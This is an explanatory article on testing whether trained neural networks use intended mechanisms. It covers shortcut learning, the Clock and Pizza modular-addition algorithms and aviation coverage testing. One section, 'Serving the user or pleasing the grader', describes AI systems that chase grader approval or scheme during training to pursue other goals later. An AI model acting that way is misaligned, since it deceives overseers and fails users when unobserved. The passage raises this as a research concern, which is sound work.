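# Checking whether trained models use the mechanisms their designers intended

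## Inductive biases, mechanisms and what a test score leaves open

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples, and adjusts the weights until the outputs match. Developers then run the trained network, usually called a model, on examples they held back. The share it gets right is its test score.

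A test score measures how often a model's answers are right. It gives much less information about how the model reaches them, which sometimes matters more. Developers choose a network's architecture or training procedure partly in the hope that the model will work in a particular way, for instance that an image classifier will use an object's shape and ignore the background. Checking whether it does is a separate task from measuring accuracy.

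### Why the examples never settle the matter

Infinitely many curves pass through any few points on a graph, and they differ everywhere else. Adding points rules out some curves but still leaves infinitely many. The same holds for any finite data set, as *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, and most of the functions that fit perfectly are useless because they only memorise the examples. Something besides the data therefore has to determine which function a model learns.

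In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). This is now usually called inductive bias, and it makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It can come from the network's architecture (its layout), the loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce), the rule for adjusting the weights, or the random weights at the start. In *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits*, Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2022) trained a two-layer and an eight-layer network on the same three data points, and the networks filled in the gaps between the points differently.

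Every learner needs an inductive bias, but none works well for every problem. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) loosely states the "no free lunch" theorem as saying that if any function at all could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. An algorithm that does well on one family of functions therefore does worse on another. At least one generalisation that fits the training examples gets every new case wrong, and a bias towards it would be plainly bad.

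Every training run has inductive biases, intended or not. A design choice is a decision about architecture, loss, data or training procedure that a developer makes to produce a certain mechanism. The mechanism is the internal computation the trained model uses to turn input into output, and the intended mechanism is the one the developer wanted.

### Two networks and one telling input

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and should return x1 if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function is ReLU(x1), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Network 1 computes ReLU(x1), and network 2 computes ReLU(x2). If x1 and x2 are equal in every training and test example, such as (2, 2), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1), both networks return 2, 0.5 and 0 and get the same score. More examples of this kind would not distinguish them. The input (1, 0) would, because network 1 returns 1 and network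 2 returns 0.

Suppose a network computes ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2) and has to learn the weights w1 and w2. Because the two inputs are equal in the training data, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training rule, changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so both weights always move by the same amount. The gap between them stays whatever it was at the random start, which therefore determines which pair training finds. If both weights start near zero and training succeeds, they end near one half each. The network then averages its inputs and returns about 0.5 on (1, 0), which matches neither of the two mechanisms considered.

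If the developer wanted the network to read x1, then network 2 is using a shortcut, which is an unintended mechanism that still gives the right answers on the usual test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as solutions that pass tests drawn from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically, whereas the intended solution passes both. Its examples include classifiers that detect grass instead of cows.

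Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested the two-feature example with images. In their training images, properties such as colour, shape and size always changed together, so a network could get a perfect score using any one of them. Test images in which the properties varied separately then showed which one a network had learned to use. Across three quite different architectures, each trained ten times from different random weights, the networks relied on colour far more than on the other properties, even though colour predicted the training labels no better.

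But a test input chosen to distinguish the mechanisms someone has thought of may not rule out others. For example, a third network could return the larger of x1 and x2, or zero if both are negative. It would match network 1 on all the training data and on (1, 0). Only an input like (0, 1) would distinguish the two.

Some differences between networks can't be revealed by any input. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks that multiply an input x by a table of weights W1 and then by a second table W2. Replacing W1 with Q·W1 and W2 with W2·Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible table, leaves the output identical for every x because the changes cancel, but the values in the middle can look entirely different. To illustrate this, they picked a solution whose internal values draw an elephant when plotted. For many purposes, such a change of internal coordinates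 doesn't count as a different way of solving the problem. "Same mechanism" is meaningful only once the developer has said which internal quantities matter.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They built a small network with feedback loops and a simple chain without any, so that both had identical input–output behaviour at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't tell the two apart, however many are run. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Trained networks can also differ internally. For example, networks that do modular addition perfectly can use different algorithms.

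### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A developer who wants network 1 can push for it in two ways. One is to cut the connection from x2, which fixes w2 at zero and is a hard constraint. The other is to keep the connection and add a small penalty on the size of w2 to the loss. Among all the weights that fit the data, w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 then has the lowest loss, so training tends towards it. This is a soft preference. If the developer adds examples whose right answer depends on x2, only the penalised network can learn to use x2. *How to Shift Bias* uses the older terms "exclusive" bias for the hard constraint and "preferential" bias for the soft preference.

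The soft version has advantages for accuracy. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) compares ways of fitting a curve. A formula that stops at x² is a hard constraint on how much the curve can bend. A formula that runs up to x¹⁵, with a penalty that increases with each power, can bend as much as the data require but fits a straight line if the points lie on one. Wilson found that the penalised formula did at least as well as both the short one and an unpenalised long one, at every data size and on all three problems he tried. He concludes that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable.

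Someone who needs assurance about a model's mechanism has a reason to prefer a hard constraint to a soft preference. A hard constraint, if it really is one, rules out the unwanted solution by design, whereas a soft preference leaves that solution available, so each trained model has to be checked.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, can detect where an object is in a picture. In theory they should respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears, because they slide one small filter across the whole picture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained an ordinary, fully connected network to tell stars from moons, it learned to go by the object's position, and they noted that a convolutional network "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design". In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, however, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) put identical patches in the top-left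 or bottom-right corner of an image, and a convolutional network with a single layer identified the corner correctly in every case. This is possible because parts of the filter never pass over an object near an edge, so training can find a filter whose response falls outside the picture in one corner and inside it in the other. In deeper networks the effect reaches far inwards. One common model could still detect position with a border of 128 pixels around the scene, which is more than the 112 pixels between the centre of a standard 224-pixel image and its nearest edge.

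Wilson also cites a finding that vision transformers, which have no such constraint built in, can treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do. The label "hard" therefore describes only the network's design, and the trained network still needs to be tested.

### Four claims in one sentence

"We chose this design so that the model would compute it that way, and it worked." Developers run at least four claims together in a sentence like that:

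1. The tendency claim: the choice makes training more likely to produce the mechanism.
2. The use claim: this trained model uses the mechanism.
3. The exclusivity claim: the model uses nothing else that matters.
4. The persistence claim: all this will still hold after further training or in new conditions.

The tendency claim is about a training procedure, so it has to be tested with several training runs that are alike except that some include the design choice and others don't. He et al. examined ten runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to". All ten runs scored between 91 and 99%. In two of them, a single attention head (one of the model's 144 small units for moving information between words) was enough to supply the answer. Four runs needed two heads,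 three needed three, and in the last run the smallest sufficient set the search found had five.

A study of planetary orbits shows that a design choice can change the mechanism a model learns, and that the model with the best test score may not use the intended one. Vafa and colleagues had trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to predict where planets go next. It predicted well, but when they trained it further to output gravitational forces, the forces followed a nonsensical law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) then varied how many past positions a simplified version could use. With two positions, the gravitational force could be read from inside the network almost perfectly (a fit of 0.999, where 1 is exact). With a hundred, the fit for the force fell to about 0.9, but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse could be read almost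 exactly. The first network seems to work with forces, as Newton did, while the second seems to fit a curve to the orbit, as Kepler did. The second also predicted better, so a developer who wanted Newton's approach but selected on test score would have rejected the first network.

That is decent evidence that the number of visible positions influences what the network represents. It is weaker evidence for the use claim, which concerns a particular set of weights. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, simple formulas that read a quantity off a network's internal values. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the network's answer depends on it. Vafa and colleagues note that when several quantities are readable, a probe cannot show which one the model is using. The force was partly readable even in the Keplerian network. Testing the use claim requires either inputs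 on which the rival mechanisms disagree or an intervention that changes the internal quantity, to see whether the answer changes as the intended mechanism predicts. It also requires enough trials. In language models from the GPT-2 family, He and colleagues found that the ordinary estimate from 100 prompts wrongly supported claims 38% of the time when those claims were false by half a percentage point.

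One good demonstration is never enough to establish the exclusivity claim, because the claim is about everything else in the model. He and colleagues counted the interventions needed for two related kinds of claim. Certifying that some small set of heads is sufficient takes only one working example, and their audits of seven language models took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. To certify that no smaller set is sufficient, they had to rule out every candidate, which took about a thousand interventions for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. Even that doesn't show that the remaining heads are unused. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) collects evidence that transformers often carry an answer along several pathways at once, including backups. Scimeca and colleagues found that, on photographs of faces, the three cues they had labelled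 (age, gender and ethnicity) could not account for the networks' full accuracy, which suggests a further, unlabelled cue. Supporting the exclusivity claim therefore requires searching for other routes and explaining any behaviour that the intended mechanism doesn't account for.

A claim that a model's mechanism persists can become outdated with further training. In the Pythia run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set changed size twelve times between consecutive saved versions. Some of those changes in size are probably small, since a set counts as sufficient once it passes a fixed threshold and a slight dip can disqualify it. The threshold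 doesn't explain the fall from 93% to 29%. Evidence about the mechanism therefore applies to only one version of the model, and a developer has to repeat the checks after further training and test the model under any new conditions.

### Serving the user or pleasing the grader

Developers often train AI assistants by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, a grader (a person or a program) scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model trained this way might be just as helpful whether it works towards what the user wants or towards whatever the grader will score highly. Ajeya Cotra, in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, calls the first kind of model "Saints" and the second "Sycophants". She adds a third kind, "Schemers", which would also do well in training, but only to pursue other goals later.

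This is the two-feature example again, with the user's wishes as x1 and the grader's preferences as x2. The two models behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. They behave differently when the grader makes a mistake or when nobody is grading, which is when people most need the model to follow the user's wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) doubt that training on a wider range of situations is enough to fix this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will score well in the new situations too, leaving training nothing to correct.

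## Two networks with perfect accuracy and different algorithms

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. Researchers often use it to study how networks compute, because the mathematics is well understood and they can check a network on every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to compute a + b mod 59, the remainder after dividing a + b by 59. They trained each network on a random 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs and discarded any run that made a mistake on the other 20%.

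They examined two of the networks, Model A and Model B, in detail. The two differ in their attention, which moves information between positions in the input. Model B has ordinary attention, which computes a weight for each position from the input and multiplies what it reads there by that weight. In Model A the weights are fixed and equal, so attention can add information from different positions but cannot multiply one input by another.

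### Adding angles or averaging points

Both networks first turn each number into an embedding, a list of values learned in training. Projected onto a suitable pair of directions, the 59 embeddings lie on a circle, with the number a at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)). Here w = 2πk/59, where k is a whole number, so adding 1 to a moves the point k places around the circle. A network usually has several such circles, each with its own k.

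Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found one way of using these circles, now known as the Clock algorithm, in a network like Model B. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

x = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a+b))

y = cos(wa)·sin(wb) + sin(wa)·cos(wb) = sin(w(a+b))

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score. In the Clock algorithm the score is x·cos(wc) + y·sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

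Model A can't multiply its inputs this way. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it uses another method, which they called the Pizza algorithm. It starts by averaging the two points, and standard trigonometric identities give the midpoint as

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The term in brackets gives a direction at half the angle the network needs. The factor in front sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and when it is negative the midpoint lands on the opposite side. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name comes from. The network has to double the angle and ignore the sign to get the answer from the midpoint.

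Absolute values do both, approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t (never off by more than about 0.17). Taking t = w(a+b)/2, the midpoint's coordinates give |x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b)). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Combining the two as before, the Pizza score for an answer c is about

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock score times an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues proved that any combination of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike contains cos(w(a−b)/2), so a network that starts by adding the embeddings cannot avoid such a factor.

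The two algorithms compute 1 + 3 differently on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The number 1 is at (0.866, 0.5) and 3 is at (0, 1). The Clock algorithm computes x = 0.866 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and y = 0.866 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.866. That point is at 120°, the position of 4. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint (0.433, 0.75), which is at 60°. From the midpoint it computes |x| − |y| = −0.317, and the same calculation with rotated axes gives 0.612. The point with these coordinates is at about 117°, so 4 gets the highest score, 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 5.

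The Clock algorithm computes 1 + 7 correctly by adding 30° and 210° to get 240°, which is the angle for 8. The Pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of zero, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same happens with 2 + 8 and 3 + 9. On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite because 59 is odd, but the extra factor still drops to about 0.03 for the worst pairs. A network can compensate by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

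### Measuring the difference

The two algorithms make different predictions about a trained network, and Zhong and colleagues turned two of these into measures.

Gradient symmetricity compares how the score responds to a small change in the embedding of a and to a small change in the embedding of b. If the network mostly works with the sum of the two embeddings, it makes little difference which one changes. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Writing Q(a,b,c) for the score of answer c and E for an embedding, the measure is

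s = average over (a,b,c) of the cosine similarity between ∂Q(a,b,c)/∂E(a) and ∂Q(a,b,c)/∂E(b)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. On 100 random triples, Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

Distance irrelevance uses only the scores of right answers. Let L(i,j) be the score the network gives the right answer for inputs i and j. Then

q = (average over d of the standard deviation of L(i, i+d) across all i) ÷ (standard deviation of L(i,j) across all pairs)

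If the score depends only on the distance d between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts for a single circle, it doesn't vary among pairs the same distance apart and q is 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat a low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for Pizza, and use a high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock. (One sentence in the paper swaps the names and calls Model A the Clock. The measurements all make it the Pizza.)

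They also intervened on the embeddings by removing everything except one circle, or a few, which they call circle isolation. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%. For each of three isolated circles in Model A, they compared all 205,379 scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza formula, 75% could have looked like decent support for the Clock formula.

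### What decides which algorithm appears

Models A and B are the two ends of a range. Zhong and colleagues defined an attention rate, α, which mixes the attention weights a network computes, M, with a table of ones, J:

M′ = α·M + (1 − α)·J

They trained one-layer networks with attention rates between 0 and 1 and widths (the length of the embedding) between 32 and 512. Low rates mostly produced Pizza and high rates mostly Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to switch to Clock. The team attributes this to extra width making the ordinary layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number.

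In the previous section's terms, this is good evidence for a tendency claim but doesn't establish a use claim. After several tries at width 1,024 with full ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues got a network with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by both measures. Some networks may be hybrids, with Clock-like and Pizza-like circles side by side. In one run with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

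The boundary also applies to only a minority of the networks. Circular embeddings appeared in 34.31% of the one-layer networks and in 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. In the others, the embeddings lay along a line or on looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind these patterns for later work, so most of their perfectly accurate networks used a mechanism that nobody had described.

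### One algorithm after all?

The Clock and the Pizza seemed to count against some researchers' hope that networks trained on the same task would learn similar mechanisms, so that understanding one would help in understanding the others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

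The exact theorem lets you identify a number from several remainders, because each remainder narrows the candidates. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime, but circles can narrow the candidates in a similar way. Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in Model A, with k = 17, 3 and 44. If the right answer is 30, the circle with k = 17 gives almost as high a score to 23 and 37, which are its neighbours on that circle. The circle with k = 3 does the same for 10 and 50, and the circle with k = 44 for 26 and 34, but only 30 scores highly on all three.

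McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that four randomly chosen circles have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other by a tenth of the maximum score. To test their account, they replaced the internal units of trained networks with fitted sine waves. The networks, which had one to four layers, remained accurate across many settings. They compared the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

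Later that year, several of the same researchers argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the two designs do not differ even at the lower level. They downloaded a Pizza and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the values that reach the first layer of units after attention. If the Clock network had already added the angles, these values should lie on a circle. In both networks the values filled a disc, the shape that averaging produces, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The team concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They also recomputed the two 2023 measures on many new networks and found that neither always separates the two kinds of attention.

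This is strong evidence against the original description of how Model B works, but weaker evidence that the two designs don't differ. The proof that rules out the Clock assumes that each unit computes one wave in a plus one wave in b, and the team notes that a few units in the ordinary-attention networks also contain a wave in a + b, which the Clock uses. The two designs looked nearly identical on the team's new measure, which records the inputs that activate each unit most. Their average gradient symmetricity was far apart, though individual networks overlapped. The accuracy of Model A, stripped to one circle, still falls to zero at some distances where Model B's does not.

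Whether the networks share a mechanism therefore depends on what is compared:

| Level of description | Constant against ordinary attention |
|---|---|
| Answers | Same: both perfect |
| Abstract algorithm | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Values entering the first layer of units | Same disc, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Effect of the distance a − b on the right answer's score | Different in Models A and B: 0.17 against 0.85 |
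| Response to a small change in either embedding | Different in Models A and B: 99.37% against 33.36% |

Suppose a developer had chosen ordinary attention so that the network would add angles. "The network shall use the Clock algorithm" would be a poor requirement, because Model B seems to meet it when judged by its scores but not when judged by its values after attention. "The network shall combine several circles" would be no better for this purpose, since Model A also meets it. A usable requirement specifies a quantity and where to measure it, for example that the values leaving the attention layer depend on a + b and not on a − b. The developer could then test it with an interchange intervention, which swaps those values between inputs. If the developer's main concern is that some pairs of numbers get unreliable answers, the requirement should apply to the scores, and it may not matter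 how the network produces them.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All of these comparisons required someone to work out a candidate algorithm first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't. It makes variants of each network by altering or removing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so each variant should keep the original's mechanism. The test then measures how well a linear formula can translate one network's internal values into another's. By this measure, each network should be closer to its own variant than to the other network about half the time if the two networks share a mechanism, and almost always if they don't. The resulting score, congruity, runs from 0 (always distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable).

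Sun and Toneva tested this on a task where they knew which method each network used. They hand-coded six ways of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They then made 100 networks for each method, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same method had high congruity. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so congruity also reflects partial similarity. On the sentence-completion task about John and Mary from the previous section, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. That agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

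A developer could in principle build a reference network with the intended mechanism and compare the trained model with it. The question of levels still applies, because the choice of which alterations count as harmless determines how fine a difference the test can detect. Sun and Toneva argue that any useful notion of equivalence has to depend on a choice like this. A high score also doesn't identify the shared mechanism, so somebody must already understand the reference network.

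### Other tasks, same problem

Networks also learn different algorithms for a simpler sum, which suggests that the variety isn't peculiar to modular addition. In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) studied networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. They generated the weights with another network, which they could push towards simpler solutions. Some of the networks used the method they expected, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which needs two hidden units per number. The most common method was |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x or its mirror image, which can share one unit among all the subtractions. A third method only approximated the answer, using randomly oriented curves. A developer who listed the possible mechanisms in advance with the same expectation would have missed the other two.

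The largest study of such differences concerns recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. Neuroscientists often train one on a task and study how it works for ideas about the brain, assuming that another training run would have produced much the same network. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical settings. That largest study, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025), measured the differences among 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as comparing two pulses separated by a delay. It compared the networks' weights (ignoring how the units are numbered), their dynamics (how the internal state moves over time) and their errors on sequences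 or delays twice as long as usual.

Networks often became more alike at one level and less alike at another. On harder versions of a task, the dynamics became more similar from run to run while the weights became less similar. The same happened when Huang and colleagues made training reshape the networks' internal features more strongly, but the errors on longer sequences also varied more, which they suspect was due to overfitting. Networks can therefore work in similar ways on familiar inputs and still behave differently on new ones.

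Larger networks were more consistent at all three levels, provided the strength of feature learning stayed fixed. Networks trained with penalties that favour fewer or simpler connections were also more consistent at all three. Huang and Rajan (2026), in a summary under the same title, recommend these measures, or harder tasks, to researchers looking for a common mechanism. The same measures could help a developer, although a mechanism that appears in every run may still be the wrong one. Some features seem to recur across runs, while others are specific to one run. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the units producing a slow rhythm stayed fairly independent of the other units in most runs, even though the networks' internal structure varied.

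Repeating ordinary training doesn't reveal every possible mechanism. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises each new network if a linear formula can predict its internal activity from the activity of earlier networks. The resulting networks solved the same tasks in ways that ordinary training had not produced. They tended to hold information in activity that changed over time rather than in a steady state, and some did better than the usual solutions under difficult new conditions.

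## Traceability and structural coverage in certified software

A requirement such as "the values leaving the attention layer depend on a + b" is useful only if someone can trace it to a part of the system and to a test. Aviation engineers have done this for decades with hand-written software, and they also have a method for finding code that no requirement explains.

The main rulebook for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA (in the US) and EUROCAE (in Europe) completed in 2011. The first version dates from 1982. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that an aircraft's software meets the airworthiness regulations (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). A company that chooses DO-178C has to follow all of it.

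The amount of work required depends on what could happen if the software failed. A separate safety assessment gives the software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E.

### Links in both directions

Suppose an aircraft can run a self-test of its equipment, which would be dangerous in flight. A high-level requirement describes what the software should do: start the self-test when the aircraft is on the ground and either the crew or a maintenance computer has requested it, and never otherwise. A low-level requirement has enough detail for a programmer to write code from it. Let A mean that there is weight on the wheels, B that the crew has pressed the button, and C that the maintenance computer has sent a request. The low-level requirement is then to set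 Start to true exactly when A is true and at least one of B and C is true. The source code is a single line:

Start := A and (B or C)

Testers also use the requirements to decide what the program should output for a given input, then run the program to check whether the output matches.

Traces link each low-level requirement to the high-level requirement it serves and to the code that implements it. They also link requirements to their tests and the results. If a requirement has no trace to code, somebody forgot to implement it, and if it has no trace to a test, nobody has checked it. An engineer should also be able to trace any line of code back to a requirement that explains why it is there. If there isn't one, the line may add a function that nobody wanted, such as a second way to start the self-test that a programmer used in the laboratory and forgot to remove.

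Some code is needed for reasons that don't come from the high-level requirements. For example, the wheel sensor might flicker on landing, so the programmer makes the software wait until the signal is steady. Developers have to record this as a derived requirement and test it like any other. They also have to report it to the people responsible for the safety assessment, who didn't ask for the delay and may see a danger in it.

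A trace from a requirement to code doesn't determine how the code does its job. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that programmers may double a number y by writing 2 * y, y + y or y / 0.5. In another of their examples, a program has to report when a traffic light is red. It can check the red lamp, or check that the green and yellow lamps are both off. They call the two versions equivalent, which is true as long as exactly one lamp is lit. If the power fails, only the second version reports red. Both versions would trace to the same requirement and pass a test of the three normal states.

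### Running the tests and explaining the gaps

Testers can't write a requirements-based test for a function that no requirement mentions. DO-178C therefore adds structural coverage analysis, which uses the tests to search the code for anything they didn't reach. It has four steps:

1. The team confirms that every requirement has tests, for abnormal inputs as well as normal ones, and that the program passes them.
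2. They run the same tests while a tool records which parts of the code are active. The tool usually inserts extra instructions to do this, so the team also runs the tests on the unaltered program and compares the results.
3. They list the parts of the code that the tests didn't exercise.
4. They find out why each gap exists and deal with it.

NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible explanations for a gap. In the self-test example they might look like this:

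| Explanation | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Nobody tested a request from the maintenance computer | Write the test from the requirement |
| Missing requirement | The code waits for a steady wheel signal, but nobody wrote that down | Write the requirement, then test it |
| Dead code, which the software doesn't need | A routine for a sensor that the aircraft no longer has | Remove it |
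| Deactivated code, meant only for certain configurations | An option for another model of aircraft | Explain it and make sure it can't run by accident |

Hayhurst and colleagues write that developers should remove dead code, while NASA allows a project to leave it in if someone records the reason and the risk.

A test written just to reach an unexercised line would raise the coverage figure, but it doesn't count under the standard, because additional tests must also come from requirements. The official guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote explains that someone who writes a test from the code tends to assume that whatever the code does is correct. Such a test can't reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, and it doesn't show why the line is there.

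Structural coverage analysis is meant to expose unintended functions and gaps in the tests. If the tests show that every intended function works, and the same tests reach all the code, an unintended function is less likely to go unnoticed. It could still be missed if the code containing it ran during a test but nobody checked everything that code did. Under the guidance, code therefore counts as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to.

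Tests that cover the source code can also miss some of the machine instructions that a compiler generates from it. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing expert Boris Beizer that tests reaching every source statement may reach 75% or less of the machine-level statements. At level A, developers must separately verify any instructions they can't trace back to the source.

### Statement, decision and condition coverage

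The software level determines which parts of the code a team counts when measuring structural coverage. Here, a condition is a single true-or-false item, such as A, and a decision is a whole logical expression, such as "A and (B or C)".

Statement coverage means that every statement in the program has run at least once. Any single test covers the self-test line. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the software-testing author Glenford Myers, who called this measure "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

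Decision coverage requires the tests to make every decision come out both true and false, and to use every entry and exit point in the program. Two tests are enough for the self-test line, for instance a crew request on the ground and one in flight. But a program that ignored requests and started the self-test whenever the aircraft was on the ground would pass both tests too.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) includes decision coverage. It also requires tests in which every condition is true at least once and false at least once, and which show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself.

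| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements that need tests | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statement |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

Testing every combination of conditions would be more thorough, but the number of combinations doubles with each condition. With 36 conditions and 100 tests a second, testing them all would take almost 22 years. MC/DC usually needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so 37 could be enough. In software from five level A systems on airliners, about 81% of roughly 20,000 logical expressions had only one condition, and only two had 36 or more.

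### MC/DC for "A and (B or C)"

The self-test line has three conditions, so MC/DC requires at least four tests. The three letters in each test's name give the values of A, B and C, with T for true and F for false.

| Test | Situation | Start |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | On the ground, crew request | True |
| FTF | In flight, crew request | False |
| TFF | On the ground, no request | False |
| TFT | On the ground, maintenance computer request | True |

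Each condition needs a pair of tests in which it alone changes and the output changes with it:

- **A:** TTF and FTF. The crew request stays the same, and the output depends on whether the aircraft is on the ground.
- **B:** TTF and TFF. The aircraft stays on the ground with no computer request, and the output depends on the crew.
- **C:** TFT and TFF. The aircraft stays on the ground with no crew request, and the output depends on the maintenance computer.

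These tests catch many simple mistakes. If the programmer had written "A and B and C", for example, TTF would give false instead of true. But four of the eight possible combinations remain untested, and the output for each could be true or false, so 2⁴ = 16 different functions pass all four tests.

One of the sixteen is "(A and B) or C", which a programmer could write by misplacing the brackets. It would let the maintenance computer start the self-test in flight. The faulty program passes all four tests with full MC/DC, because the same three pairs isolate its conditions too. The test FFT, a computer request in flight, would expose the mistake. A careful tester would probably include it, since the requirement rules out self-tests in flight, but the coverage figure would not show that it was missing.

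The figure also depends on how the programmer writes the logic. "(A and B) or (A and C)" gives the same output as the original line for every input, but the four tests no longer achieve MC/DC. The standard treats the two occurrences of A as separate conditions, and showing the effect of the second one takes a test with A false and C true. This extra test would also happen to catch the misplaced brackets. Nobody can change one A while holding the other fixed, so in 2001 a team from the certification authorities backed a method called masking, in which other conditions may change as long as it is clear from the logic that they don't affect the outcome.

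Splitting the line makes the job easier instead:

X := B or C

Start := A and X

Now TTF, TFF and FFT are enough for MC/DC on each of the two lines. In these tests, C changes X but never changes Start, so they don't show that a maintenance request can start the self-test.

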